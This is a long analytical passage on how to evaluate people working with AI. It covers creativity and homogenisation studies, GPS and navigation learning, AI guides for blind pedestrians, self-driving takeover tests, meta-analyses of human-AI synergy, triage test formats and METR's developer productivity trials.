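Kumar, Jordan and colleagues ran two withdrawal tests in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), one on producing ideas and one on finding a single solution. In the first, 460 people thought of unusual uses for three everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and some saw seven strategies for finding ideas. Everyone then played Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for one more object without help.

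People who had seen strategies were less original on this last object than people who had never had AI, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. Those who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from people without AI on either measure. They may have made little use of the AI's ideas, since the ideas they wrote during the assisted rounds scored nearly half a point lower on a five-point scale than the ones they were shown.

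In the second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for shelf, log and worm. People who had earlier received hints solved 10.6 percentage points fewer of the unaided problems than people who had worked without AI, with an interval of 2.7 to 18.6. The analysis seems to treat each person's two answers as independent, so the interval may be slightly too narrow. Again, people who had received complete answers did not differ significantly from those who had worked without AI.

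This is the reverse of the result in the Turkish mathematics trial, where a tutor that gave hints avoided most of the harm done by one that gave answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the long lists of hints may have tired people or interrupted their own thinking. A conversation with a good coach could work differently. Their results are a reason to test whether a coaching tool protects people's creativity rather than assume it does, but they cover only the first few minutes after people use it.

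Kumar and colleagues also report that ideas from different people in the strategy group remained more alike after the AI was gone. To measure this, they drew seven ideas at random from each group, 150 times in all, and compared the draws. They should have resampled the people instead. A significance test on draws of ideas is unreliable, because drawing 1,500 times would make the same difference look more certain without adding any participants.

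### From one model and one prompt to the world

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, every AI idea came from the same model and a nearly identical prompt. Outside the laboratory, people use different models, ask for different things, or don't use AI at all. The invented stories show how much this could matter. Suppose that two stories written with AI have a similarity of 0.50 on average, and that all other pairs have 0.35. If a share *s* of writers use AI, then

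average similarity = 0.35 + 0.15s²

If half of all writers use AI, the average rises to about 0.39, a quarter of the increase when everyone uses it. If those writers are also split evenly among three models, and stories from different models are no more alike than stories written without AI, the average is about 0.36.

But different models may give similar answers. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models from different companies listed unusual uses for objects, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Some of the change could come from answers becoming more similar in length or layout, which the analysis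 did not control for.

Varying the settings or instructions may not add much variety either. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories by people and found the models' stories consistently more alike. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their word choice more random, did little to change this. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that people who bring their own plan probably add more variety than people who only reword a request.

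Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the data-science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT appeared, the code became more alike in variable names and other routine details, but the variety of approaches did not change significantly. Approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more AI-written code, so some narrowing is possible. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts that similarly found style becoming more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

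Burtch attributes this to people choosing the method themselves and leaving the details to the AI. If so, what becomes uniform depends on what people delegate. A novelist who asks only for smoother sentences may lose some individual style but keep their own plot, while one who asks for a plot may get the same one as other writers. Kaggle contestants also have a strong reason to differ, because they are trying to beat one another.

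Experiments can also understate the loss of variety, because participants usually write once and never read one another's work. Doshi and Hauser describe a possible spiral in which writers turn to AI because readers prefer the results, and published fiction becomes more alike as more writers use it. A publisher could estimate the effect on its own writers by randomly assigning them to work without AI, with one shared model, or with any model they like. Over several months, those using AI would write their own prompts, and the publisher would then compare the finished manuscripts across the three groups.

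## Running the evaluation in navigation

Success is easier to score in navigation than in fiction, because a traveller either reaches the destination or doesn't. But someone who arrives with a phone's help may not be able to find the way back without it, so a team has to test both the trip with the phone and the return without it. If a car or an aircraft steers itself, the person on board has to notice when something goes wrong and take control, which a team can test by deliberately causing a problem.

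### Testing what people know of a route

In a typical study, people follow a route with guidance while researchers record whether they arrive, how long they take, how far they travel and how often they go wrong. The researchers then take the guidance away and test what people have learned.

| Test | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scene recognition | Say whether they passed the place in a photograph | People can recognise a corner without knowing which way to turn there |
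| Retracing | Travel the route again without guidance | One wrong turn can spoil the rest of the test |
| Pointing | Point towards places they can't see | Pure guessing gives an average error of 90°, so an error of 50° is still poor |
| Sketch map | Draw the route or mark places on an outline | Some people know the way but draw badly |

*Navigating by Design* (2025) avoids the problem with retracing by putting drivers back on the route after a wrong choice, so that each junction gets its own score.

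In a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, 66 people walked to six places in a city, each about 140 to 300 metres away. *Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that 22 of them used a phone with GPS and 23 used a paper map. The rest had no aid, but a researcher had walked each route with them beforehand. The GPS users walked farther and more slowly than the map users, stopped more often, and showed less knowledge of the routes when they sketched them.

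The groups did not differ in whether they reached their goals, according to a review by Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), *GPS use and navigation ability*. The review reports that sketches differed between the GPS users and the people without an aid. That comparison probably exaggerates the harm from GPS, because the people without an aid had walked each route twice before drawing it. Ishikawa and colleagues also partly blamed unfamiliar technology and a screen too small to show the walker and the destination together. Those problems have mostly gone, so the slower walking is weak evidence about phones today.

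### Habitual GPS use

An experiment like Ishikawa's tests what people learn about one route, so it can't show whether years of GPS use make people worse at finding their way in general. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal how much they had used GPS over their lives, then tested them without it in two virtual mazes. Those with more hours of GPS use drew less accurate maps of a maze (correlation −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people.

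Thirteen of the 50 participants returned about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more in map drawing, with a correlation of −0.52. Dahmani and Bohbot's confidence interval for this correlation excludes zero, but it is one-sided and comes from resampling only 13 people. A conventional 95% interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.12. Across both parts of the study, they report 55 correlations between GPS use and maze performance. Sixteen were significant, and in all of them more GPS use went with worse performance. That is more than chance would normally produce, although the measures overlap.

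It is harder to tell whether GPS use or poor navigation came first. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people with high ratings learned faster but made more mistakes once the paths were rearranged. People who navigate badly may therefore have used GPS more without realizing they were bad at it. Anxiety could also be a factor, since *How is GPS used?* cites studies in which people who depended more on GPS were more anxious about finding their way.

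The pooled evidence differs by type of study. Miola and colleagues found a correlation of −0.18 between GPS use and knowledge of an environment, with an interval from −0.28 to −0.08. All five correlational studies of this outcome found a negative relationship. Of the six experiments that compared GPS with another way of navigating, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation performance. Lasting harm is possible, but showing it would take an experiment that randomly assigned some regular users to go without GPS for months and then tested everyone unaided.

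### Guidance designed for learning

Guidance can also leave some decisions to the walker. In *Rethinking GPS navigation* (2021), Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues tested Soundscape, a Microsoft app whose headphone sound seems to come from the destination. The walker hears which way the destination lies but has to choose the streets. The researchers randomly assigned 53 Microsoft employees and interns to use either the sound beacon or spoken turn-by-turn directions while looking for five places on the company's campus.

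| Average error afterwards | Interns, turn-by-turn | Interns, beacon | Employees, turn-by-turn | Employees, beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing from the start | 37° | 17° | 21° | 22° |
| Pointing from a new spot | 51° | 34° | 35° | 31° |
| Marking places on a map | 178 m | 86 m | 108 m | 88 m |

The beacon roughly halved two of the three error measures for the interns, who had been on campus for less than three weeks. Employees who already knew the campus gained little. Walking distances were about the same with either kind of guidance, so the interns learned more without walking farther.

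The pointing test somewhat favours the beacon, because the beacon gives people the direction of each place throughout the walk. The map test is better evidence that people learned the layout. Each arm had only about a dozen interns, who took the tests straight after the walk. An experimenter read out the turns because navigation apps were unreliable on the campus paths.

Guidance that lets people choose their own route may suit some of them less well. Takahashi and Ishikawa found in *Methods for Presenting Destinations in Pedestrian Tourist Navigation* that people with a poor sense of direction tended to walk farther when their phone showed only an arrow towards the destination. A team testing this kind of guidance should therefore report results for weak navigators separately.

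Removing turn instructions alone may not be enough to help people learn. In *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility*, Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in Melbourne to walk about 1.5 km with Google Maps either giving turn-by-turn directions or only showing the route. The final analysis covered 195 students.

| | Turn-by-turn | Route on a map |
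|---|---|---|
| Wrong turns and other errors | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| Looks at the phone | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Turns drawn correctly afterwards | 86.1% | 87.1% |

None of these differences was significant, and Savino and colleagues planned the study to detect only large effects. Still, if the two groups were about equal in size, the interval for turns drawn correctly runs from about 4 points in favour of turn-by-turn to 6 points against it, so a large loss of learning is unlikely. Both groups had the route chosen for them, which may be why they learned about the same amount. Students who used navigation apps more often were also slightly better at drawing changes of direction, the opposite of what Dahmani and Bohbot's results suggest.

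### AI that describes the surroundings

The experiments so far used conventional software, which looks up a route and announces or displays it. Their results probably apply to any guide that chooses the turns, since the walker has equally little to decide. But they can't show how people cope with a newer AI model that describes camera images, sometimes incorrectly.

*LandmarkLens* (Li, Sechayk and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to circle useful landmarks in a virtual-reality street, in addition to the usual turn instructions. Eight people with a poor sense of direction each walked one route with the circles and one without. With the circles, they recognised 79% of scenes correctly, compared with 65% without, and drew more landmarks on their maps. They were no better at remembering which way they had turned (68% with the circles and 73% without, not a significant difference).

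The gain in recognition may not come from better choices of landmark. People took 6 minutes 24 seconds with the circles and 3 minutes 55 seconds without, so they had much longer to look around. Every route scene in the test also came from a spot where the system had placed a circle. The recognition result leaves out one of the eight participants as an outlier. She had said that clearing the circles distracted her from where she was going. Such distraction is a possible harm of the system, so a larger study should include people like her in its main result.

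*Navig-AI-tion* (Lystbæk, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of audio guidance for 12 people walking outdoors: Google Maps, an AI model that mentioned landmarks, and the same model with a directional sound that played when the walker faced the wrong way. People left the route least often with the sound. The AI's descriptions alone did not reduce errors. At a dead end on one route, walkers made eight wrong turns with the descriptions alone, three with Google Maps and none with the sound. The AI sometimes confused left and right. It also took 3.3 seconds to respond, during which a walker covers about 4.5 metres.

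People who used the sound were no better than the others at pointing to places they had visited, unlike the interns in Clemenson and colleagues' experiment. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a benefit. The sound also marked the next turn rather than the destination, so people still didn't have to work out a route. A newer model would probably respond faster and make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not give walkers more to decide.

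### Guides for blind and low-vision pedestrians

A mistake that a sighted pedestrian would look up and correct can be dangerous for a blind one. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) includes a sample instruction to "turn right slightly in the 9 o'clock direction", even though 9 o'clock is to the left. Soundscape was designed for people with impaired sight, but everyone in Clemenson and colleagues' experiment could see normally or with glasses, so the results don't establish that blind users learn more with a beacon.

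Researchers often start with tests that put no one at risk. In *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind people tried an AI assistant remotely, on photographs taken in advance. They preferred a fast answer, which the system might later correct, over a slow one that was right the first time. That preference is useful to designers, but it needs testing on a real pavement, where someone may step off the kerb before the correction arrives. Participants also pointed out that "walk straight" is a poor instruction over a long distance, because small deviations add up.

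Users' confidence does not measure safety either. Participants in *WanderGuide* (2025), a study of a robot that guides blind people around buildings, said they felt confident exploring without a white cane. To interpret that, a team needs to know how often the robot would have led them into something. *StreetNav* (2023) comes closer to what a street test needs. Blind participants used both street-camera guidance and a GPS app at a real junction, in varied order. The study covered veering off course, obstacles, road crossings and finding the destination. The GPS app gave no help with obstacles or crossings, so it was a weak comparison for those tasks.

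A companion who can step in makes such a test safer, and each intervention counts as a failure of the guide. Small trials can still miss serious risks. If eight people make ten crossings each without an intervention, the true rate of dangerous crossings could be as high as about 4%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier. At that rate, someone who crosses ten roads a day would face a dangerous crossing about every three days.

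How much a blind user needs to learn about a route depends on what the guide is for. If it makes possible a trip that someone could not otherwise take alone, it is valuable even if they learn nothing, but they may still need to get home when the battery dies. A withdrawal test should therefore remove the AI but leave people their cane or guide dog, and check whether they can retrace the route or reach a safe place to get help. In *Navigation beyond Wayfinding* (2026), people first walked a route with their cane or dog and an experimenter's instructions, then retraced it with a robot. Because the robot came second, the study can't measure what people learned from it, and their familiarity with the route may have made the robot look better.

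### Taking over from a car that drives itself

A takeover test usually takes place in a driving simulator. The car drives itself while the driver watches the road or, if the system allows it, does something else. Then a hazard appears, such as a stopped lorry, and the car either signals the driver to take over or gives no warning. The simulator records when the driver looks up, touches the wheel, and first brakes or steers. It also records how well the driver handles the hazard, such as how close the car comes to a collision and whether it leaves its lane.

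A failure without warning tests whether the driver was watching at all. A good result after a request to take over is no evidence of that, because the request tests whether the driver can get ready in time.

A short delay can make a large difference. If the car travels at speed *v*, the lorry is a distance *d* ahead and the driver brakes after *t* seconds, then the braking needed to stop in time is

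deceleration = v² / 2(d − vt)

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with the lorry 210 metres ahead, a driver who brakes after 2 seconds must decelerate at 3 m/s² to stop in time, which is firm but ordinary braking. After 4.5 seconds the driver needs 6 m/s², an emergency stop, and after 5.5 seconds 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage. Response time alone can mislead, because a driver who swerves into an occupied lane within a second would have the fastest time despite causing the worst outcome.

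To tell how much of the delay comes from the automation, the team needs the same drivers, or similar ones, to meet the same hazard while driving manually. It should also give most weight to each driver's first event, because people who have met one stopped lorry will be looking out for the next, as with frequent planted errors. Takeover tests therefore need many drivers, since each can be truly surprised only once.

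Evaluators also have to combine the result with how often the car needs help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 km and drivers fail to rescue it 1 time in 100, which is one failure every 100,000 km. A better car needs rescuing once every 10,000 km, but its drivers are less attentive and fail 1 time in 20, which is one failure every 200,000 km. The better car and its driver together fail half as often, even though the car needs rescuing only a tenth as often.

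### Cameras that watch the driver

Many cars use a camera to estimate where the driver is looking, and sound a warning if the driver looks away for too long. To check the camera, a team can compare its output with people's judgements of the same video, and count the long looks away that it missed and the false warnings. This standalone evaluation doesn't show whether the warnings make driving safer. To test that, the team needs to randomly switch the warnings on for some drivers and off for others, then expose all of them to a hazard.

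Such a trial could find that drivers look at the road more but are no better at taking over, perhaps because they have learned to glance up just often enough to avoid setting off the camera's alert. Steering wheel sensors have a similar weakness, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without paying attention to the road.

### Testing pilots without the automation

The aviation finding that Margondai and colleagues cite comes from a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation weakens pilots' grasp of the situation more than their manual skills. A test should therefore score the two separately. In a simulator, a team could first have pilots fly an approach by hand and measure how far they stray from the right height and speed. The team could then take away the map display, ask the pilots where they are and what they should do next, and make an instrument fail without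 telling them.

A poor score on the second part would show what pilots need to practise, but not that automation caused the weakness. An airline could find out more by testing new pilots before they start flying highly automated aircraft and again every year, with a random half getting extra simulator sessions without the map. For people who supervise newer AI systems, the test should also include failures that training did not cover. A conventional autopilot follows rules that a pilot can learn, but a car that has learned to drive from data may fail in ways its driver has never seen.

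## Comparing results from different evaluations

To compare workflow evaluations, researchers usually pool them in a meta-analysis, which converts their results to a common scale and averages them. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same three researchers, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI.

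| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes with an AI-only arm | 370 | 171 |
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two results in the right-hand column describe different sets of experiments. The augmentation figure comes from 451 experiments, while the synergy figure comes from only the 54 of them that also tested the AI alone, and these may be unusual. The synergy figure is also less stable, because leaving out eight outlying experiments changes it from −0.35 to −0.20. The difference between the −0.35 estimate and the 2024 one is −0.12, with an interval of about −0.35 to 0.11, so we can't conclude that synergy has got worse since 2024.

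A small part of the shortfall may arise because researchers calculate synergy by comparing the combination's score with the higher of the scores that people and the AI get separately. Suppose people and the AI would each get 80% of cases right in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The higher score will average about 81.7%, so a combination that also gets 80% will seem to fall about 1.7 points short on average. This bias is largest when people and the AI are about equally good, and it shrinks as studies get larger.

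### When combinations do better

In the 2024 data, synergy depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone, averaging 0.46 when people did and −0.54 when the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
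|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 9 points | 9 points |

The AI was more useful for the hotel review task when judged by augmentation, but more useful for the bird task when judged by synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

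In *AutoAnalysis*, both augmentation and synergy were larger when people and the AI divided the work. In one such experiment from the 2024 data, the AI classified an image itself if its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and passed the other images to people. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

Other findings are less consistent. *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger augmentation and that crowdworkers gained less than other participants, but neither factor was significant in the 2024 analysis. The 2024 analysis found better synergy in creative tasks than in decisions (0.19 against −0.27), although the true effect for creative tasks could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues call the 2026 comparisons exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests,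 and experiments that divide the work may differ from others in several ways.

*AutoAnalysis* has another source of error, because AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. A second AI agent, using another company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full-text review, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 10% of papers could still contain such an error. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger augmentation, possibly because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to appear in journals.

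### What an effect size hides

Both meta-analyses use Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two arms by the spread of participants' scores:

g = J × (mean with AI − comparison mean) / standard deviation

*J* corrects for small samples. With *n₁* and *n₂* people in the two arms, it is about 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9), or 0.98 for 20 people in each. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

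Dividing by the spread lets evaluators combine marks out of 10 with percentages or minutes, but the same practical gain can then produce very different effect sizes. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 6 points in two hospitals. If radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points in the first hospital, *g* is 1.2. If the standard deviation is 15 points in the second, perhaps because it employs both trainees and specialists, *g* is 0.4. The first result looks three times as large, although patients gain the same from both.

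The length of the test also affects *g*. Suppose radiologists' true accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each reads 20 scans, chance raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to about 10.2 points, and a 6-point gain gives a *g* of 0.59. If each reads 200 scans, the standard deviation is only about 5.7 points, and the same gain gives a *g* of 1.04. Vaccaro and colleagues note that studies in the 2024 analysis estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images to as many as 500, and that their model doesn't account for this variation.

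An effect size also expresses gains in speed and gains in accuracy in the same units, so a hospital that wants to use someone else's result should look up the original result in points or minutes. Researchers can help by publishing these figures for every arm, along with the standard deviation and the number of cases per person.

### How much the true effect varies

The average can be precise even if individual settings differ greatly. Meta-analyses often describe heterogeneity with a statistic called *I²*, the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance in sampling:

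I² = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and *v* is the typical sampling variance of a result. In *AutoAnalysis*, *I²* was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy.

Readers can't tell from a high *I²* how much the true effects differ. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the studies have standard errors of 0.03, *I²* is about 92%. It is also about 92% if the standard deviation is 0.7 and the standard errors are 0.2. The average effect is a good guide to a new setting only in the first case.

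A prediction interval is more useful, because it estimates where the true effect in a new study would probably lie:

95% prediction interval ≈ g ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

*SE* is the standard error of the average, about 0.04 for augmentation in *AutoAnalysis*. With an assumed τ of 0.7, the interval is 0.53 ± 1.37, or from about −0.8 to 1.9. AI could therefore substantially worsen performance in one workplace and greatly improve it in another. If true effects follow a bell curve, AI would make people perform worse in about 22% of settings, even though the confidence interval for the average, 0.45 to 0.61, is well above zero.

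An assumed τ of 0.7 is realistic, since τ in the 2024 meta-analysis was about 0.63 for augmentation and 1.09 for synergy. The synergy figure gives a prediction interval of about −2.4 to 1.9 and implies that people and AI together would outperform either one alone in about 42% of settings. This is fairly close to the raw results, in which 140 of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks (44%) showed positive synergy. So the negative average is a poor reason to assume that a particular combination will fail.

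Nearly half of the variation in augmentation in the 2024 data was between results from the same experiment, such as results for different versions of an interface or different measures of performance. Even a study that closely resembles a hospital's plans can therefore mislead the hospital if it copies the software but not the way people used it.

### One word for two comparisons

Studies sometimes use the same word for different comparisons. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two chatbots. Their "AI Synergy" benchmark is the gain over people working alone, which other researchers call augmentation. People working alone got 55.5% right, and the gain was 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

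GPT-4o alone got 71% right. Adding the 24-point gain to the 55.5% that people got alone gives 79.5%, so the gain over the better party was roughly 8.5 points, about a third of the gain over people alone. Llama alone got only 39% right, so people were the better party and the gain is 16 points by either definition. The weaker model therefore produced more synergy when measured against the better party. These sums are rough because the gains of 24 and 16 points come from a statistical model that adjusts for question difficulty and people's ability.

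Riedl and Weidmann do have evidence of synergy in the stricter sense, which they define in words as a gain that neither party's contribution alone can explain. In their study, people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. But comparing their 24 points with the −0.35 from *AutoAnalysis* would mean comparing augmentation with synergy.

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older dataset in which 1,621 people received one-way advice from an AI, with explanations but no conversation. In that dataset, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Results from chatbots and from one-way advice may therefore differ even when the AI is equally accurate. The original study had found that people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, this finding held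 for judging the tone of texts but not for law-school reasoning questions.

The arms also change over time. Suppose people alone get 80% right, the AI alone gets 85% and the two together get 88%. Two years later, people alone still get 80%, but a new model gets 95% alone and people working with it get 93%. Augmentation has risen from 8 to 13 points, while synergy has fallen from 3 points to −2. People using the AI now make fewer mistakes, but anyone who tracked only synergy would conclude that the collaboration had got worse. A comparison across years should therefore report the score of each arm as well as the differences.

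### The same cases in four formats

A test of an AI system can give very different results depending on how it asks for the answer. For example, the ChatGPT Health test mentioned earlier made the system answer with one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Its advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* tested six other models on the same test's 60 basic cases in four formats.

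| Case and answer format | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Not urgent enough, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall scores differ by less than 6 points, but the rate for emergencies triples from the first format to the third. In the free answers, models typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two language models then had to match this advice to a lettered answer option, and they usually chose "within 24–48 hours".

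Each format produced new answers, so the study can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. The emergency rates also depend on only four cases and two diagnoses, asthma and a complication of diabetes. These rates are good evidence that the format matters, but weak evidence of how often any model misses emergencies.

Format can also change how models compare. In a separate test on one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural messages improve performance, but the researchers withdrew that general claim after the larger test gave the opposite result.

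Trials with people have the same problem. In one trial, patients might choose from five options, while in another, researchers interpret what patients say they would do. The two trials could produce different error rates even if the patients had the same intentions.

### When people refuse to work without AI

A comparison also fails if the people in the human-only arm differ from those who use AI, or do different work. Two studies of software developers by the research organisation METR show how quickly this can happen.

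In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, randomly choosing for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. This gap is a reason not to compare trials that timed people with surveys of how much time people think they saved.

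METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The change from 19% slower in the first study to 18% faster in the second does not necessarily measure progress in AI.

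METR itself considers the new data an unreliable signal. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the arm without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

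These choices probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time needed by 10% on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 30% on average. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly randomised trial will measure a saving of 10%. Adding participants wouldn't correct this, because tasks like the other four would still be left out.

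Time had also become harder to measure. Developers often did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, so the hours they recorded for it no longer had a clear meaning.

METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but they would reveal less about long-term use. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but they would no longer work on projects they know. Assigning each developer to work always or never with AI would prevent them from holding back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would detect smaller effects less reliably. If almost everyone refuses to give up AI, it may be better to compare two AI systems or two ways of using one, though the trial would then no longer measure augmentation.

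### What standards could fix

Researchers have proposed several ways to make evaluations easier to compare.

| Remedy | What it standardises | Local detail it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cards | How researchers describe a study | Anything without a field on the card |
| A shared panel of testers | Recruitment, scenarios and indicators | An organisation's own staff, data and rules |
| A common testing programme | Scenarios, types of test and scoring | Problems that the scenarios don't include |
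| Shared benchmark tasks | Cases, quality thresholds and pay | The mix of cases in each workplace |
| Living reviews | Which studies count and how to code them | Original units and details of the workflow |

SPHERE, the template by Ma and colleagues, takes the least effort to use of these. A card describes what a team evaluated, how, with whom, for how long and how it checked the results. The example card for the journalism tool is short, but it includes that the participants were 12 professional journalists in sessions of up to an hour, so a reader can tell that the result isn't directly comparable with one from a six-month trial. But none of the card's 18 aspects covers the comparison arms or the version of the model, so a team could complete it without revealing whether it tested the AI alone. Fields for these two details would be more useful than most of the existing ones. The DECIDE-AI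 guideline for clinical studies already includes the version.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) would standardise the testing itself. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe a "testing sandbox" in which large remote panels use commercial AI systems, and a "metrics hub" that turns the observations into indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience. They want to measure differences in how people phrase questions, adapt their work and interpret output, rather than treat them as noise. This addresses a weakness of benchmarks. But for high-stakes risks, the panels would work on safe proxy tasks, so a hospital would still learn little about its own nurses and alerts. FRAME is still a plan, and its white paper gives no results showing that the indicators predict what happens in a workplace.

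The US standards institute NIST has already tried a common programme, ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The pilot used three scenarios (TV spoilers, meal planning and finding a route) and three types of test (tests of the model, attempts to make it misbehave, and use by ordinary testers). Annotators judged the conversations and testers answered questionnaires. These data show how the applications behaved and what people thought of them, but not what the testers could have done without AI.

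ARIA combines the results in a "measurement tree", in which each branch feeds into an overall risk score. The overall score can hide important differences. Suppose one application has risk scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 on the three types of test, and another has 0.3 on all of them. Both average 0.3, but the first does much worse when testers try to make it misbehave. The tree keeps the separate scores visible, so organisations should compare those before they look at the total. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the method, reports that the pilot scored only one dimension of risk, whether an application was valid and reliable, so a low score is not evidence that an application is safe in other ways. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run evaluations of this kind.

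Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) propose shared benchmark tasks and an open repository for raw data, code and interaction logs. Raw data would let others recalculate results in points instead of standard deviations. Shared tasks are harder to get right, because a task that every hospital can use may not represent the work at any of them, and developers may train their models on it. Teams also have to agree on the scoring. Xuan and colleagues point out that two benchmarks can record the same kind of interaction but support different claims if one scores only final success and the other also scores recovery from mistakes.

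As a compromise, each team could add a small set of shared cases to its own. Suppose radiologists at two hospitals both gain 5 points from an AI system on the same 50 scans, but on their own hospital's scans one group gains 2 points and the other gains 8. The difference then probably comes from the scans, not the radiologists. Each hospital keeps its local test, and reading the shared scans takes only a few hours.

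*AutoAnalysis* is a living review, which adds new studies as they appear. It searches for papers that cite or are cited by those it already includes, and repeats the analysis on a schedule. This keeps the average up to date, but only with peer-reviewed work, so METR's 2026 update would not qualify. Repeating the analysis often also makes it more likely that some result will be significant by chance. The link between dividing the work and synergy, with a *p*-value of 0.031, could easily lose significance at the 5% level in one update and regain it in the next. Citations of a living review should give the version's date, and a finding like this one should persist through several updates before anyone redesigns a workflow around it.
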